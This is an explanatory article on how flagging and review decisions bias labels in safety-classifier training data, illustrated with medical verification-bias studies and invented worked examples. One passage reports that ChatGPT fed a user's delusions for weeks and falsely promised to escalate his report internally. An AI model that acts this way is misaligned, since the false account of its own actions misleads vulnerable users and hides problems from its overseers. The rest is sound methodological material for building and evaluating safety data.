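# When the decision to record an example reveals its label in safety training data

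## How the decision to record an example can reveal its label

A safety classifier sorts text, images or whole conversations into harmful and harmless. A reward model scores a chatbot's candidate answers during training, which pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Both learn from labelled examples. Many of those examples come from live traffic, and nobody can read all of it, so a person or a filter has to choose which conversations to flag, escalate, review or save. This choice is called the recording decision.

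People and filters mostly record what looks suspicious, so the decision to record an example is already a guess about its label. A dataset built this way has good labels for suspicious cases and few or none for the rest. It may also contain signs that an example was considered suspicious, which a model can learn to detect without judging the content. Medical researchers have written about this problem, called verification bias, since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have studied a closely related problem, called selective labels, since 2017.

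### One conversation on its way to a training set

Suppose a user spends an hour asking a chatbot about door locks, alarm systems and when a particular neighbour is out. The user may be a novelist, a worried friend or a burglar. Whether a classifier ever learns from the conversation depends on several decisions, and the people who make them are mostly thinking about something other than training data.

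OpenAI made one of these decisions before the user typed anything, when it chose what its filters should look for. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

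How long a chat is stored can also depend on whether it was flagged. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts, a chat that the user deletes is removed from the company's back-end systems within 30 days. If an automated system has flagged the chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain after the text is gone. For business customers, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention of 30 days for the company's most capable models, followed by deletion unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep the data. It also offers some eligible customers a temporary option of no retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the company receives a signal about the type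 of activity but its staff never see the content, even after a flag, so anyone building a training set would have the flag without the example.

Suppose the conversation about locks is kept and a filter flags it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which classifiers, blocklists and other automated tools pick out conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. The staff may find a violation, escalate the case for closer review, or dismiss it or give it low priority. A conversation that no tool picks out does not reach them by this route. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a stricter rule. No employee can read a retained conversation by default, and the company gives a flag as an example of what can allow human review. Reviewers may also know how the filter classified a conversation before they judge it. Microsoft,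 describing its abuse monitoring for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, writes that its employees "either confirm or correct" the classification.

Users also decide what gets recorded. When a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. Some other attempts to get a conversation recorded fail. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions of grandeur ChatGPT had fed for nearly a month. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised to "escalate this conversation internally".

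Banned users can appeal, and their appeals also produce labels. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a working moderation pipeline that feeds labels corrected on appeal back into training. These corrections will tend to change "violation" to "no violation", since people rarely appeal unless a platform has punished them. The same pipeline keeps the model's own label when its score is very high or very low, subject to spot checks, and sends the cases in between to human annotators.

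The last stage is the training set. Anthropic lists a safety flag as grounds, separate from the user's consent, for using a consumer's conversation, including to train models for its Safeguards team. If a user has not agreed to training, a flag is therefore one of the few ways their conversations can enter the training set.

### Three faults

To keep the faults apart, let X be the content of a conversation and Y its true label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Let T be the filter's result, 1 if it flags the conversation. Let V be 1 if someone obtained a reference label, the most trustworthy judgment available, such as a careful expert review or, in medicine, a biopsy. The letters T and V come from *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), which studies the same arrangement in medical tests.

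The most obvious fault is that labels exist only for suspected cases, so Y is available where V = 1 and blank elsewhere. This is called the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which takes more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which cases deserve investigation, and the dataset shows whether the child was later placed outside the home only for those cases. A model trained on such records estimates P(Y = 1 | X, V = 1), the chance of harm given the content and given that somebody thought the case worth checking, instead of the intended P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of harm given the content alone.

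Testing the model on held-out records will not expose the difference, because those records have the same gap. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicted neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, found that models could perform about equally well on patients with known labels and still make drastically different predictions for patients without them. Using a model can also recreate the gap in later training data. In the formal setup of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a label appears only when the current model's score passes a threshold, so each model determines which labels are available to train the next one.

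A worse mistake, and an easy one to make, is to fill the blanks with zeros, which counts unrecorded cases as harmless. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the observed label as a product, V × Y in the notation above, which is 0 whenever V is 0, whatever Y is. The paper keeps the selection indicator V alongside the product, so unrecorded cases remain identifiable. A dataset that keeps the product but drops V no longer distinguishes cases nobody checked from cases found harmless.

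Posts on the social network Bluesky show how often those zeros can be wrong. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues labelled 1,000 random posts by hand under the platform's own policy. They judged 27 unsafe, but Bluesky's moderation service had flagged only 6, so it had missed at least 21. Those errors are a small share of the random posts, but errors are much more common near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a classifier most needs correct labels. Of the 1,000 unflagged posts most similar to ones the service had moderated, 34.6% were unsafe.

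The remaining fault, triage leakage, lies in the content of the examples and can occur even when every label is present and correct. Suppose the reviewers' escalation tool saves each conversation together with the warning banner that the filter inserted. If banners are more common in harmful examples than in harmless ones, a model can predict Y from the banner, and it will do badly on new conversations that have not been through a filter.

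Class imbalance is a more familiar problem that resembles these three faults but needs a different remedy. It means only that one class is much rarer than the other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 100,000 messages would therefore hold about 50 of the former and 10 of the latter, which is very little to learn from, but the sample would not be distorted. Conversely, a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples can have all three faults. Arifin and Yusof's method treats the two kinds of problem separately. It uses a weight to correct for each patient's chance of verification, and an optional further step balances the numbers of sick and healthy patients.

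The other problem is annotator error, where someone reviews a conversation and labels it wrongly, or where competent reviewers disagree. Clinicians who rated chatbot responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. Adding a second and third reader helps with annotator error, but not with conversations that nobody opened. The two problems overlap when a reviewer who knows the filter's verdict leans towards it, because the reviewer's errors then also depend on T.

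### Measures and assumptions

Four measures describe a filter and the traffic it works on:

| Measure | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of truly harmful cases that the filter flags | P(T = 1 \| Y = 1) |
| Specificity | Share of truly harmless cases that it leaves alone | P(T = 0 \| Y = 0) |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly harmful | P(Y = 1 \| T = 1) |
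| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are truly harmful | P(Y = 1) |

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. OpenAI illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 99 of the 100 who have the disease and 9,999 who don't, so about one flagged person in a hundred would be sick. Precision is still easier to measure than sensitivity, because reviewers read flagged cases anyway, while measuring sensitivity requires counting the harmful cases that the filter missed.

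Many models give a score instead of a yes or no. The usual summary of their performance is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the model tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

Whether a dataset with missing labels can be repaired depends largely on two assumptions. One is that labels are missing at random, meaning that, given what the system logged, the absence of a label does not depend on the label itself: P(V = 1 | X, T, Y) = P(V = 1 | X, T). The name is misleading because the assumption can hold even when reviewers read nearly all of one group and hardly any of another, as long as the log contains everything related to the label that guided their choice. It fails when they act on label-related information that is not in the log, such as a phone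 call from a worried relative.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Doctors test patients with normal-looking ECGs mainly because of symptoms or blood results, which the models were not given, so the tested patients with normal ECGs are unusually sick. For any given ECG, the odds of such hidden disease among tested patients equal the odds among all patients multiplied by the ratio of the testing rate for patients who have it to the rate for those who do not. With the most selective testing policy in the paper's simulation, that ratio is about six for the most normal-looking input and exactly one for the most alarming. A model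 trained on the tested group can therefore learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease.

On real patients, the three models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among the tested and 0.381 to 0.478 among the untested. These AUCs measure different outcomes, because the untested had no catheterisation result and the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days instead. The change of outcome is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since models trained on forms of the disease that do show on an ECG kept AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709.

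The other assumption, overlap, requires every kind of example to have a nonzero chance of being recorded. Statisticians call this recording probability, P(V = 1 | X, T), the propensity. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that overlap is often a reasonable assumption under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so court records contain little or nothing about how such defendants behave when released. Similarly, a company whose reviewers read only flagged conversations has no reviewer labels for the rest.

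### An invented example

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 are harmful. A filter flags 600 of the harmful ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so its true sensitivity is 60% and its true specificity is 95%.

| | Harmful (Y = 1) | Harmless (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (T = 1) | 600 | 4,950 | 5,550 |
| Not flagged (T = 0) | 400 | 94,050 | 94,450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

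Reviewers read every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the rest, and their verdicts are always right. The recording probability is 1 for a flagged conversation and 0.01 for any other. Labels are missing at random because only the filter's result and a chance draw determine which conversations are reviewed. Overlap holds because every unflagged conversation has some chance of being reviewed. The company knows the row totals because it can count its own flags, but it does not know how the second row divides into 400 and 94,050.

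## Verification and referral bias: who is checked and who arrives

Suppose the company in the invented example wants to measure how well its filter works. Only the conversations its reviewers have read have trustworthy labels. These are the 5,550 flagged conversations, of which 600 are harmful, and about 945 unflagged ones from the random 1%, of which about 4 are harmful. An analyst who treats this reviewed set as representative of the traffic will see that the filter flagged 600 of the 604 harmful conversations and report a sensitivity of 99.3%, when the true figure is 60%. Of the roughly 5,890 harmless conversations in the set, the filter did not flag about 940, so the analyst will report a specificity of 16%, when the true figure is 95%.

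Every label in this calculation is correct. The error arises entirely because reviewers read all of the flagged conversations but few of the others.

### The distortion formulas

Write Sn for the filter's true sensitivity and Sp for its true specificity. Suppose reviewers check each flagged conversation with probability a and each unflagged one with probability b, and that nothing else influences their choice. Of all harmful conversations, the filter flags a share Sn, and reviewers check a fraction a of those. The filter misses a share 1 − Sn, and reviewers check a fraction b of those. The apparent sensitivity is the flagged part of what the reviewers checked:

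apparent sensitivity = Sn·a / (Sn·a + (1 − Sn)·b)

For harmless conversations the correct result is no flag, so a and b change places:

apparent specificity = Sp·b / (Sp·b + (1 − Sp)·a)

With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the first formula gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.004), or 99.3%. The second gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.05), or 16%.

The formulas are simpler in terms of odds. A sensitivity of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 that the filter catches a harmful conversation. Unequal checking multiplies those odds by a/b, which is 100 here, giving 150 to 1, or 99.3%. The odds for specificity, 19 to 1, shrink by the same factor to 0.19 to 1, or 16%.

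So only the ratio of the two checking rates matters. If the company halved its reviewing, reading half the flagged conversations and 0.5% of the rest, the distortion would be the same. Doubling the number of reviewers would reduce it only if they changed the ratio. A large ratio also makes apparent sensitivity almost useless for comparing filters. A much worse filter that caught only 30% of harmful conversations would still appear to catch 97.7%. If reviewers never open an unflagged conversation, b is 0, and any filter that catches something and also raises some false alarms will appear to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

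These errors can lead a company to fix the wrong problem. An engineer who believed the figures of 99.3% and 16% would probably make the filter flag fewer conversations, even though its real weakness is that it misses 400 harmful ones.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a milder case. Doctors screen 500 people for cancer with an imaging test, and 100 have abnormal images. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms the disease in 50. Another 40 people have a biopsy despite a normal image, and 5 of them have the disease. Here a is 75/100 and b is 40/400, a ratio of 7.5. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Begg and Greenes's correction, which scales the biopsy results in each group up to the group's full size, gives 57% and 91%. The test misses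 many cancers, but the uncorrected figures make false alarms look like its main problem.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) studies algorithms that classify patients from their electronic health records. Its simulations show the same pattern. Analyzing only the verified patients overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points and understated specificity by 38.1.

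### Why precision survives

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, so calculating it requires only flagged conversations. If checking depends only on the filter's result, reviewers see a random part of the flagged group, which contains about the same share of harmful conversations as the whole group. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | T = 1, V = 1) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1). The company's precision is 600 out of 5,550, or 10.8%. If reviewers had time for only a tenth of the flagged conversations, picked at random, they would expect to find about 60 harmful ones among 555, which is again 10.8%. For the same reason, the share of unflagged conversations that are harmless is 99.6% in both the whole traffic and the random 1%.

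The analyst has to count precision directly. Calculating it from the distorted sensitivity and specificity and the true prevalence of 1% gives about 1.2%.

Measured precision can be biased when reviewers use anything besides the flag to decide what to read. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, make this point about doctors, who often decide on further tests from a patient's history as well as from the result under study. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), which treats the problem as one of missing data, adds age and gender as possible influences on the choice. Suppose the company's reviewers can read only half of the flagged conversations and start with the ones that look worst. If they reach 480 of the 600 harmful ones this way, precision among the 2,775 conversations they read will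 be 17.3%. That figure is correct for those conversations, but it overstates the filter's precision by more than half.

### The exercise electrocardiogram

Doctors have long faced this problem. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein, in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, tried to explain why so many diagnostic tests that first looked promising had proved worthless. They found that many studies had included too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients. Researchers had also failed to keep the interpretation of the test independent of the diagnosis, which could make a test look better than it was. One way to lose that independence is to let the test result decide who gets a definitive diagnosis.

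Verification bias was common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* collects several early counts. Philbrick, Horwitz and Feinstein found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Verification bias is often hard to avoid. A surgeon cannot biopsy a tumour that the scan did not show, because the surgeon does not know where to put the needle. In angiography, doctors thread a catheter into the blood vessels and inject a dye that shows up on X-rays. This carries a risk of serious complications, and de Groot and colleagues note that doctors now consider it unethical to use angiography to look for lung clots in low-risk patients.

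The exercise electrocardiogram shows how large the effect can be. The patient walks on a treadmill while electrodes record the heart's electrical activity, and the doctor looks for a drop in the ST segment of the trace, which suggests that the heart muscle is short of blood. The reference test is coronary angiography. In ordinary practice, patients with an abnormal trace are more likely to have an angiogram than those with a normal one, so a is larger than b. Cardiologists call the resulting error workup bias.

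*Exercise-induced ST depression in the diagnosis of coronary artery disease* (1989) pooled 147 published reports on 24,074 patients, all of whom had had both an exercise test and coronary angiography. Sensitivity averaged 68% but ranged from 23% to 100% across reports, and specificity averaged 77% but ranged from 17% to 100%. Study characteristics explained less than 35% of that variation.

In *The electrocardiographic exercise test in a population with reduced workup bias*, Froelicher, Lehmann and colleagues (1998) report on QUEXTA, a study of 814 consecutive patients who came to 12 American veterans' hospitals with angina, the chest pain typical of heart disease. All had agreed to have both the exercise test and angiography, so even patients with a normal trace had an angiogram. Doctors reading the traces by eye achieved a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 85%. Some workup bias probably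 remained, since a quarter of the patients had had tests before.

In American guidelines on exercise testing, Gibbons (2002) set the pooled results beside those of a few studies that had avoided workup bias by the same method:

| Studies | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 147 pooled reports | 24,074 | 68% | 77% |
| 58 of those reports, which left out patients with an earlier heart attack | 11,691 | 67% | 72% |
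| 3 studies without workup bias | over 1,000 | 50% | 90% |
| QUEXTA | 814 | 45% | 85% |

QUEXTA may well be one of the three studies in the third row, so the last two rows may not be independent evidence. But both differ from the pooled results in the direction the formulas predict, and the size of the gap is plausible. Starting from either row, it would be enough for patients with an abnormal trace to have angiography 1.7 to 2.7 times as often as those with a normal one to produce figures like the pooled ones.

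About half of the patients in QUEXTA had coronary disease. In a group like that, the pooled figures imply that 29% of people with a normal trace have the disease, and the QUEXTA figures imply 39%.

Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2013) reported on a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 49,006 patients. The meta-analysis measured how often doctors referred patients for catheterisation after each kind of test result and used those rates to adjust the pooled estimates. The adjustment lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, as in QUEXTA.

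Recent work still reports numbers like the older ones. Sonaglioni, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Exercise Stress Testing, Stress Echocardiography, Myocardial Scintigraphy*, pooled studies published since 1990 and found a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 61% for the exercise test. They excluded studies that lacked confirmation by angiography. This rule does not prove that workup bias is present, because a study can send all its patients for angiography whatever their exercise test result, but it does not remove the bias either. The 66% may therefore not hold for everyone who takes the test.

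Crawford's *Is Exercise ECG Testing Dead?* discusses a later analysis of SCOT-HEART, a trial in patients with suspected angina. Among patients who had angiography, the exercise test had a sensitivity of only 39% and a specificity of 91%. The low sensitivity is surprising because, according to the formulas, counting only these patients should have pushed it up. A likely explanation is that the trial gave a randomly chosen half of its patients a CT scan of the heart's arteries. A scan can reveal narrowed arteries in someone whose exercise test was normal, and that person may then have an angiogram. Checking therefore did not depend on the exercise test alone, so the simple formulas did not apply.

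### When suspected and unsuspected cases get different checks

Researchers often check the patients who tested negative with a cheaper reference test. This is called differential verification, and it biases the results when the two reference tests do not detect the same cases. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* gives the example of a study of D-dimer, a blood test for clots. Patients with a positive result had a lung scan, while patients with a negative result had only routine follow-up. Someone with a negative result and a clot that caused no symptoms could go undiagnosed during follow-up, and the study would then count the blood test as correct.

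The same thing can happen when only some of the negatives get the weaker check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a large study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had an angiogram. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up that showed no evidence of a clot. According to the review, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

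Suppose reviewers read every conversation that the invented filter flags, and the company treats an unflagged conversation as harmless unless somebody complains about it within a month. Suppose also that people complain about a tenth of the harmful conversations the filter missed and about none of the harmless ones. Of the 400 missed conversations, 40 now count as harmful and 360 as harmless. The filter appears to have caught 600 of 640 harmful conversations, a sensitivity of 93.8% instead of 60%. Its apparent specificity rises only from 95.00% to 95.02%, because the mislabeling adds just 360 conversations to the 99,000 harmless ones.

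Using complaints as a stand-in for review is in one respect worse than leaving the unflagged conversations unlabelled, because every conversation then has a label and both figures look respectable. If the company had left those conversations unlabelled, it would have seen a specificity of 16% and might have suspected a problem with the measurement.

De Groot and colleagues measured the effect using data from a study in which doctors tested whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. Patients who failed this test were to have an X-ray. Those who passed were to have a telephone call after 7 to 10 days and return only if their answers gave cause for concern, but 181 of them had an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these 181 patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone who passed. They calculated that the share without a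 fracture was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97% that the doctors had wanted.

The right reference test is not always obvious. A pathologist who examines a removed appendix can find a few inflamed cells that would have healed without surgery, whereas follow-up shows whether the patient recovered. De Groot and colleagues point out that recovery may matter more to a doctor. Safety teams can similarly base a reference label on an expert's reading of a conversation or on what the user later did. But if a dataset uses one for flagged conversations and the other for the rest, its definition of harm depends on whether a conversation was flagged. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting a test's accuracy separately for each reference standard.

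*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that partial and differential verification affect estimates of test accuracy. The sources of bias it examined generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

### Who arrives

QUEXTA addressed which patients get an angiogram, but not how those patients came to be in a hospital. They had chest pain, had sought help for it, and had agreed to an invasive procedure. About half had coronary disease, far more than in the general population. Even if doctors check every patient who arrives, the results may not hold for people who never come, a problem called referral bias. Some writers, including de Groot and colleagues, also list that term as a synonym for verification bias.

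Referral usually changes a test's sensitivity and specificity as well as the prevalence of disease among the people tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why. Most diseases come in degrees. Diabetes, for instance, can be defined as a fasting blood glucose of at least 7.0 millimoles per litre, and any measurement of glucose contains some error. The error rarely matters for a person whose true level is 4 or 15, but it can easily misclassify a person at 6.9 or 7.1. How often the test is wrong therefore depends on how many of the people tested have levels close to 7.0.

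In a mostly healthy population, most people with diabetes are only just over the threshold, so the test misses many of them. Most people without diabetes are far below the threshold, so false alarms are rare. Among patients whom a doctor already suspects of having diabetes, those who have it are sicker and those who don't are closer to the threshold, so sensitivity is higher and specificity is lower. Usher-Smith and colleagues found that sensitivity and specificity each varied by 30% in simulations with prevalence ranging from about 2% to about 50%.

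The exercise test behaves this way too. According to Gibbons, it is more sensitive in patients with disease in three coronary arteries than in patients with disease in one. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the test's positive likelihood ratio (the rate of positive results among the sick divided by the rate among the healthy) was 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and only 3.8 in those with higher pressure. Like unequal checking, sicker patients raise sensitivity and lower specificity, so they may explain part of the gap between the pooled studies and QUEXTA. The published figures do not separate the two causes.

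The effect is not always detectable. In a review of 23 meta-analyses, prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity in about a third. Where specificity changed, it fell by between 0.1 and 0.5% for each percentage point of extra prevalence. The total drop can be large, because prevalence may be 40 points higher among referred patients than among the public.

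Researchers can also create a misleading spectrum by taking their sick and healthy subjects from different places. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. In one study, which compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In another, which uses people from the general population, the sensitivity is 72% and the specificity 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's coughing patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first study's figures, but 50% according to the second's.

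Harmful conversations vary in severity, and harmless ones vary in how easily a filter can distinguish them from harmful ones. In a random sample of traffic, the harmless conversations are mostly about recipes, homework and code, and a filter for burglary advice will rarely flag them by mistake. The harmless conversations sent to a reviewer are more likely to come from novelists and locksmiths. The filter's specificity on one group is therefore not a reliable estimate of its specificity on the other, even if every conversation in both is labeled correctly.

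### Rude conversations and dangerous ones

Selection can also create a correlation between two unrelated traits, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Joseph Berkson, a statistician and physician at the Mayo Clinic, described it in 1946, although *Taming Entanglement* (2025) also cites 1921 work by the geneticist Sewall Wright as an early source.

*The ABL Rule and the Perils of Post-Selection* (2026) gives an example of patients who share a symptom. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect a tenth of the population, and either one causes the symptom. Of every 100 people, on average, 9 have only the first disease, 9 have only the second, and 1 has both. A doctor who sees only the 19 people with the symptom will find that 10 have the first disease and 10 have the second, including 1 who has both. If the diseases were unrelated in this group, about 5 of the 19 would have both. Because the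 81 people with neither disease never came to the surgery, the doctor may well conclude, wrongly, that one disease protects against the other.

The same can happen when staff escalate conversations. Suppose 10% of 100,000 conversations are rude, 1% are dangerous, and the two are independent. Staff escalate every conversation that is rude or dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Share dangerous |
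|---|---|---|---|
| Rude, all of them escalated | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Polite, in the whole traffic | 900 | 89,100 | 1% |
| Polite, among those escalated | 900 | 0 | 100% |

Rudeness is unrelated to danger across all traffic, but it strongly predicts safety among the 10,900 escalated conversations, because a polite conversation was escalated only if somebody found it dangerous. A model trained on this set will learn to treat rudeness as a sign that a conversation is safe.

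The model will also do very well on held-out examples from the same set. Even a crude model that calls every polite conversation dangerous and every rude one safe is right on 99.1% of the escalated conversations, with an AUC of 0.95. Across all traffic, it is right 10.8% of the time, and its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. It would flag 89,100 harmless conversations and miss the 100 that are both rude and dangerous.

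Unlike in the earlier examples, reviewers here have read every conversation in the dataset and labelled it correctly. The dataset lacks the 89,100 polite, harmless conversations that nobody had a reason to escalate. Labels are not missing at random, because a polite conversation gets a label exactly when it is dangerous. Overlap also fails, because polite, harmless conversations have no chance of entering the dataset, and reweighting the 10,900 conversations that did enter cannot add any.

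In practice, staff escalate less consistently, which weakens the effect, but it is hard to eliminate. If staff also escalated 1% of the polite, harmless conversations by mistake, 891 more would enter the set, and about 50% of the polite conversations in it would be dangerous, compared with 1% of the rude ones. If they escalated 5%, about 17% of the polite conversations in the set would be dangerous. As long as staff escalate every dangerous conversation, the false relation disappears only if they escalate harmless conversations at the same rate for rude and polite users.

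The heart patients Schubert and colleagues studied are a medical example of the same kind, since either an alarming ECG or worrying symptoms could lead doctors to order the invasive test.

### Records full enough to use

Sometimes the selection happens long after the data were collected, when a researcher throws out incomplete records. How complete a record is can depend on how ill the patient was, so this seemingly good practice can select patients by how ill they were.

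Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured this in 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at three affiliated hospitals in New York. To measure health independently of how much was in the record, they used the rating that an anaesthetist gives after assessing the patient in person. They included patients from class 1 (normal and healthy) to class 4 (severe disease that is a constant threat to life) and left out the two higher classes, which are rare. They counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had a laboratory result or an order for medication.

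After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and other factors, patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. More than half of all the patients had no medication orders. A study that required at least one order would exclude most of these patients, with healthier patients the most likely to be excluded. Rusanov and colleagues conclude that stricter data requirements produce samples of sicker patients.

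Living organ donors and women giving birth after uncomplicated pregnancies, who made up 18% of the patients, were an exception. Nearly all were in the two healthiest classes, but they had laboratory results on an average of 6.5 days, compared with 3.4 for everyone else, because pregnancy and donation involve routine tests. Patients' records grow when they receive medical attention, and illness is only the most common reason for that attention. The study covered only people who had needed anaesthesia, mostly at a specialist centre, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere.

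A sparse record can also belong to someone who was extremely ill. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) used hospital records to repeat an earlier pneumonia study that had sorted patients into five classes by severity. In their first attempt, with 18,715 cases, the class that should have been the healthiest had almost twice the death rate of the next one. Some of those patients had arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department before staff could write much down. Because their records listed few symptoms, they were placed in the lowest-severity class.

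Hripcsak and colleagues then kept only cases with a formal diagnosis of pneumonia and, for patients admitted to hospital, a discharge summary. This left 1,935 cases, about a tenth of the original number, and the death rates now agreed with those in the earlier study. The rate in the most severe class was slightly low, perhaps because the new rule had removed some of the sickest patients. The researchers could tell the smaller set was better only because they had the earlier study to compare it with.

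Chat logs may be open to the same kind of error. Anthropic may keep a deleted consumer chat for much longer if an automated system flagged it. A researcher who asked for conversations at least six months old could therefore get deleted chats that had been flagged, but not unflagged chats deleted at the same time.

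## Triage leakage: traces of a human decision inside the data

Suspicion affects which cases enter a dataset, and it also leaves traces in their records. Suppose a doctor sees that a patient looks grey and confused, suspects an infection and orders a blood test. The hospital's computer stores the order with its time and priority, and later the result. Patients whose doctors are worried about them die more often than other patients, so the order predicts death to some extent even if the result is normal. A model trained on the hospital's records can learn this without learning anything about infections. The record probably doesn't include the patient's colour, so the order may be the model's best evidence of it.

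Rusanov and colleagues found that sicker patients have more tests, and the timing of those tests is informative too. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated in one year, and checked whether each was alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, simply having an order for the test was associated with whether the patient survived, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of those tests, patients with an order were more likely to die. They were more likely to survive if the order was for one of the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

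The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. Timing was the better predictor of survival for 118 of 174 tests. The white blood cell count shows how large the effect can be. An abnormal count can be a sign of infection or leukaemia, but some patients with normal counts did much worse than patients with abnormal ones:

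| White blood cell count | Alive three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night, or repeat it within a day, unless they think the patient is sick. Early-morning tests are also more common among inpatients, but that explained only part of the effect of the hour. The models in this study were deliberately simple, each using one laboratory test plus age, sex and race. Timing might matter less in a model that used the patient's whole record.

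The warning banner described earlier is a trace of the same kind. The invented filter flags 60% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. If the company labels all the traffic correctly but leaves the banner in the flagged conversations, a model that uses only the banner will have an AUC of 0.775 on this data, since the AUC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. On new conversations, its AUC will be 0.5.

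A model that uses both the banner and the content will fail less obviously. In the training data, a banner multiplies the odds of harm by 12 (60% divided by 5%), and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.42 (40% divided by 95%). If the model treats the banner and the content as separate evidence, it will cut its estimate of the odds of harm by more than half for every new conversation, because none of them has a banner. The ranking may still look reasonable, but a threshold the company chose on the old data will miss harmful conversations that it would previously have caught.

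### What the process alone can predict

Training a model on little besides such traces can show how much they reveal. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) did this with hospital bills, which list what the hospital did but omit test results, vital signs and notes. They distinguish data that exist because a clinician made a decision, such as a prescription or a non-routine test order, from routine orders and direct measurements of the patient.

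The data covered 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, using a patient's demographic details, the circumstances of admission and the charges from the first calendar day. A published model that used full medical records had reached 0.95. The gaps were similar for readmission within 30 days (0.71 against 0.77) and for unusually long stays (0.82 against 0.86).

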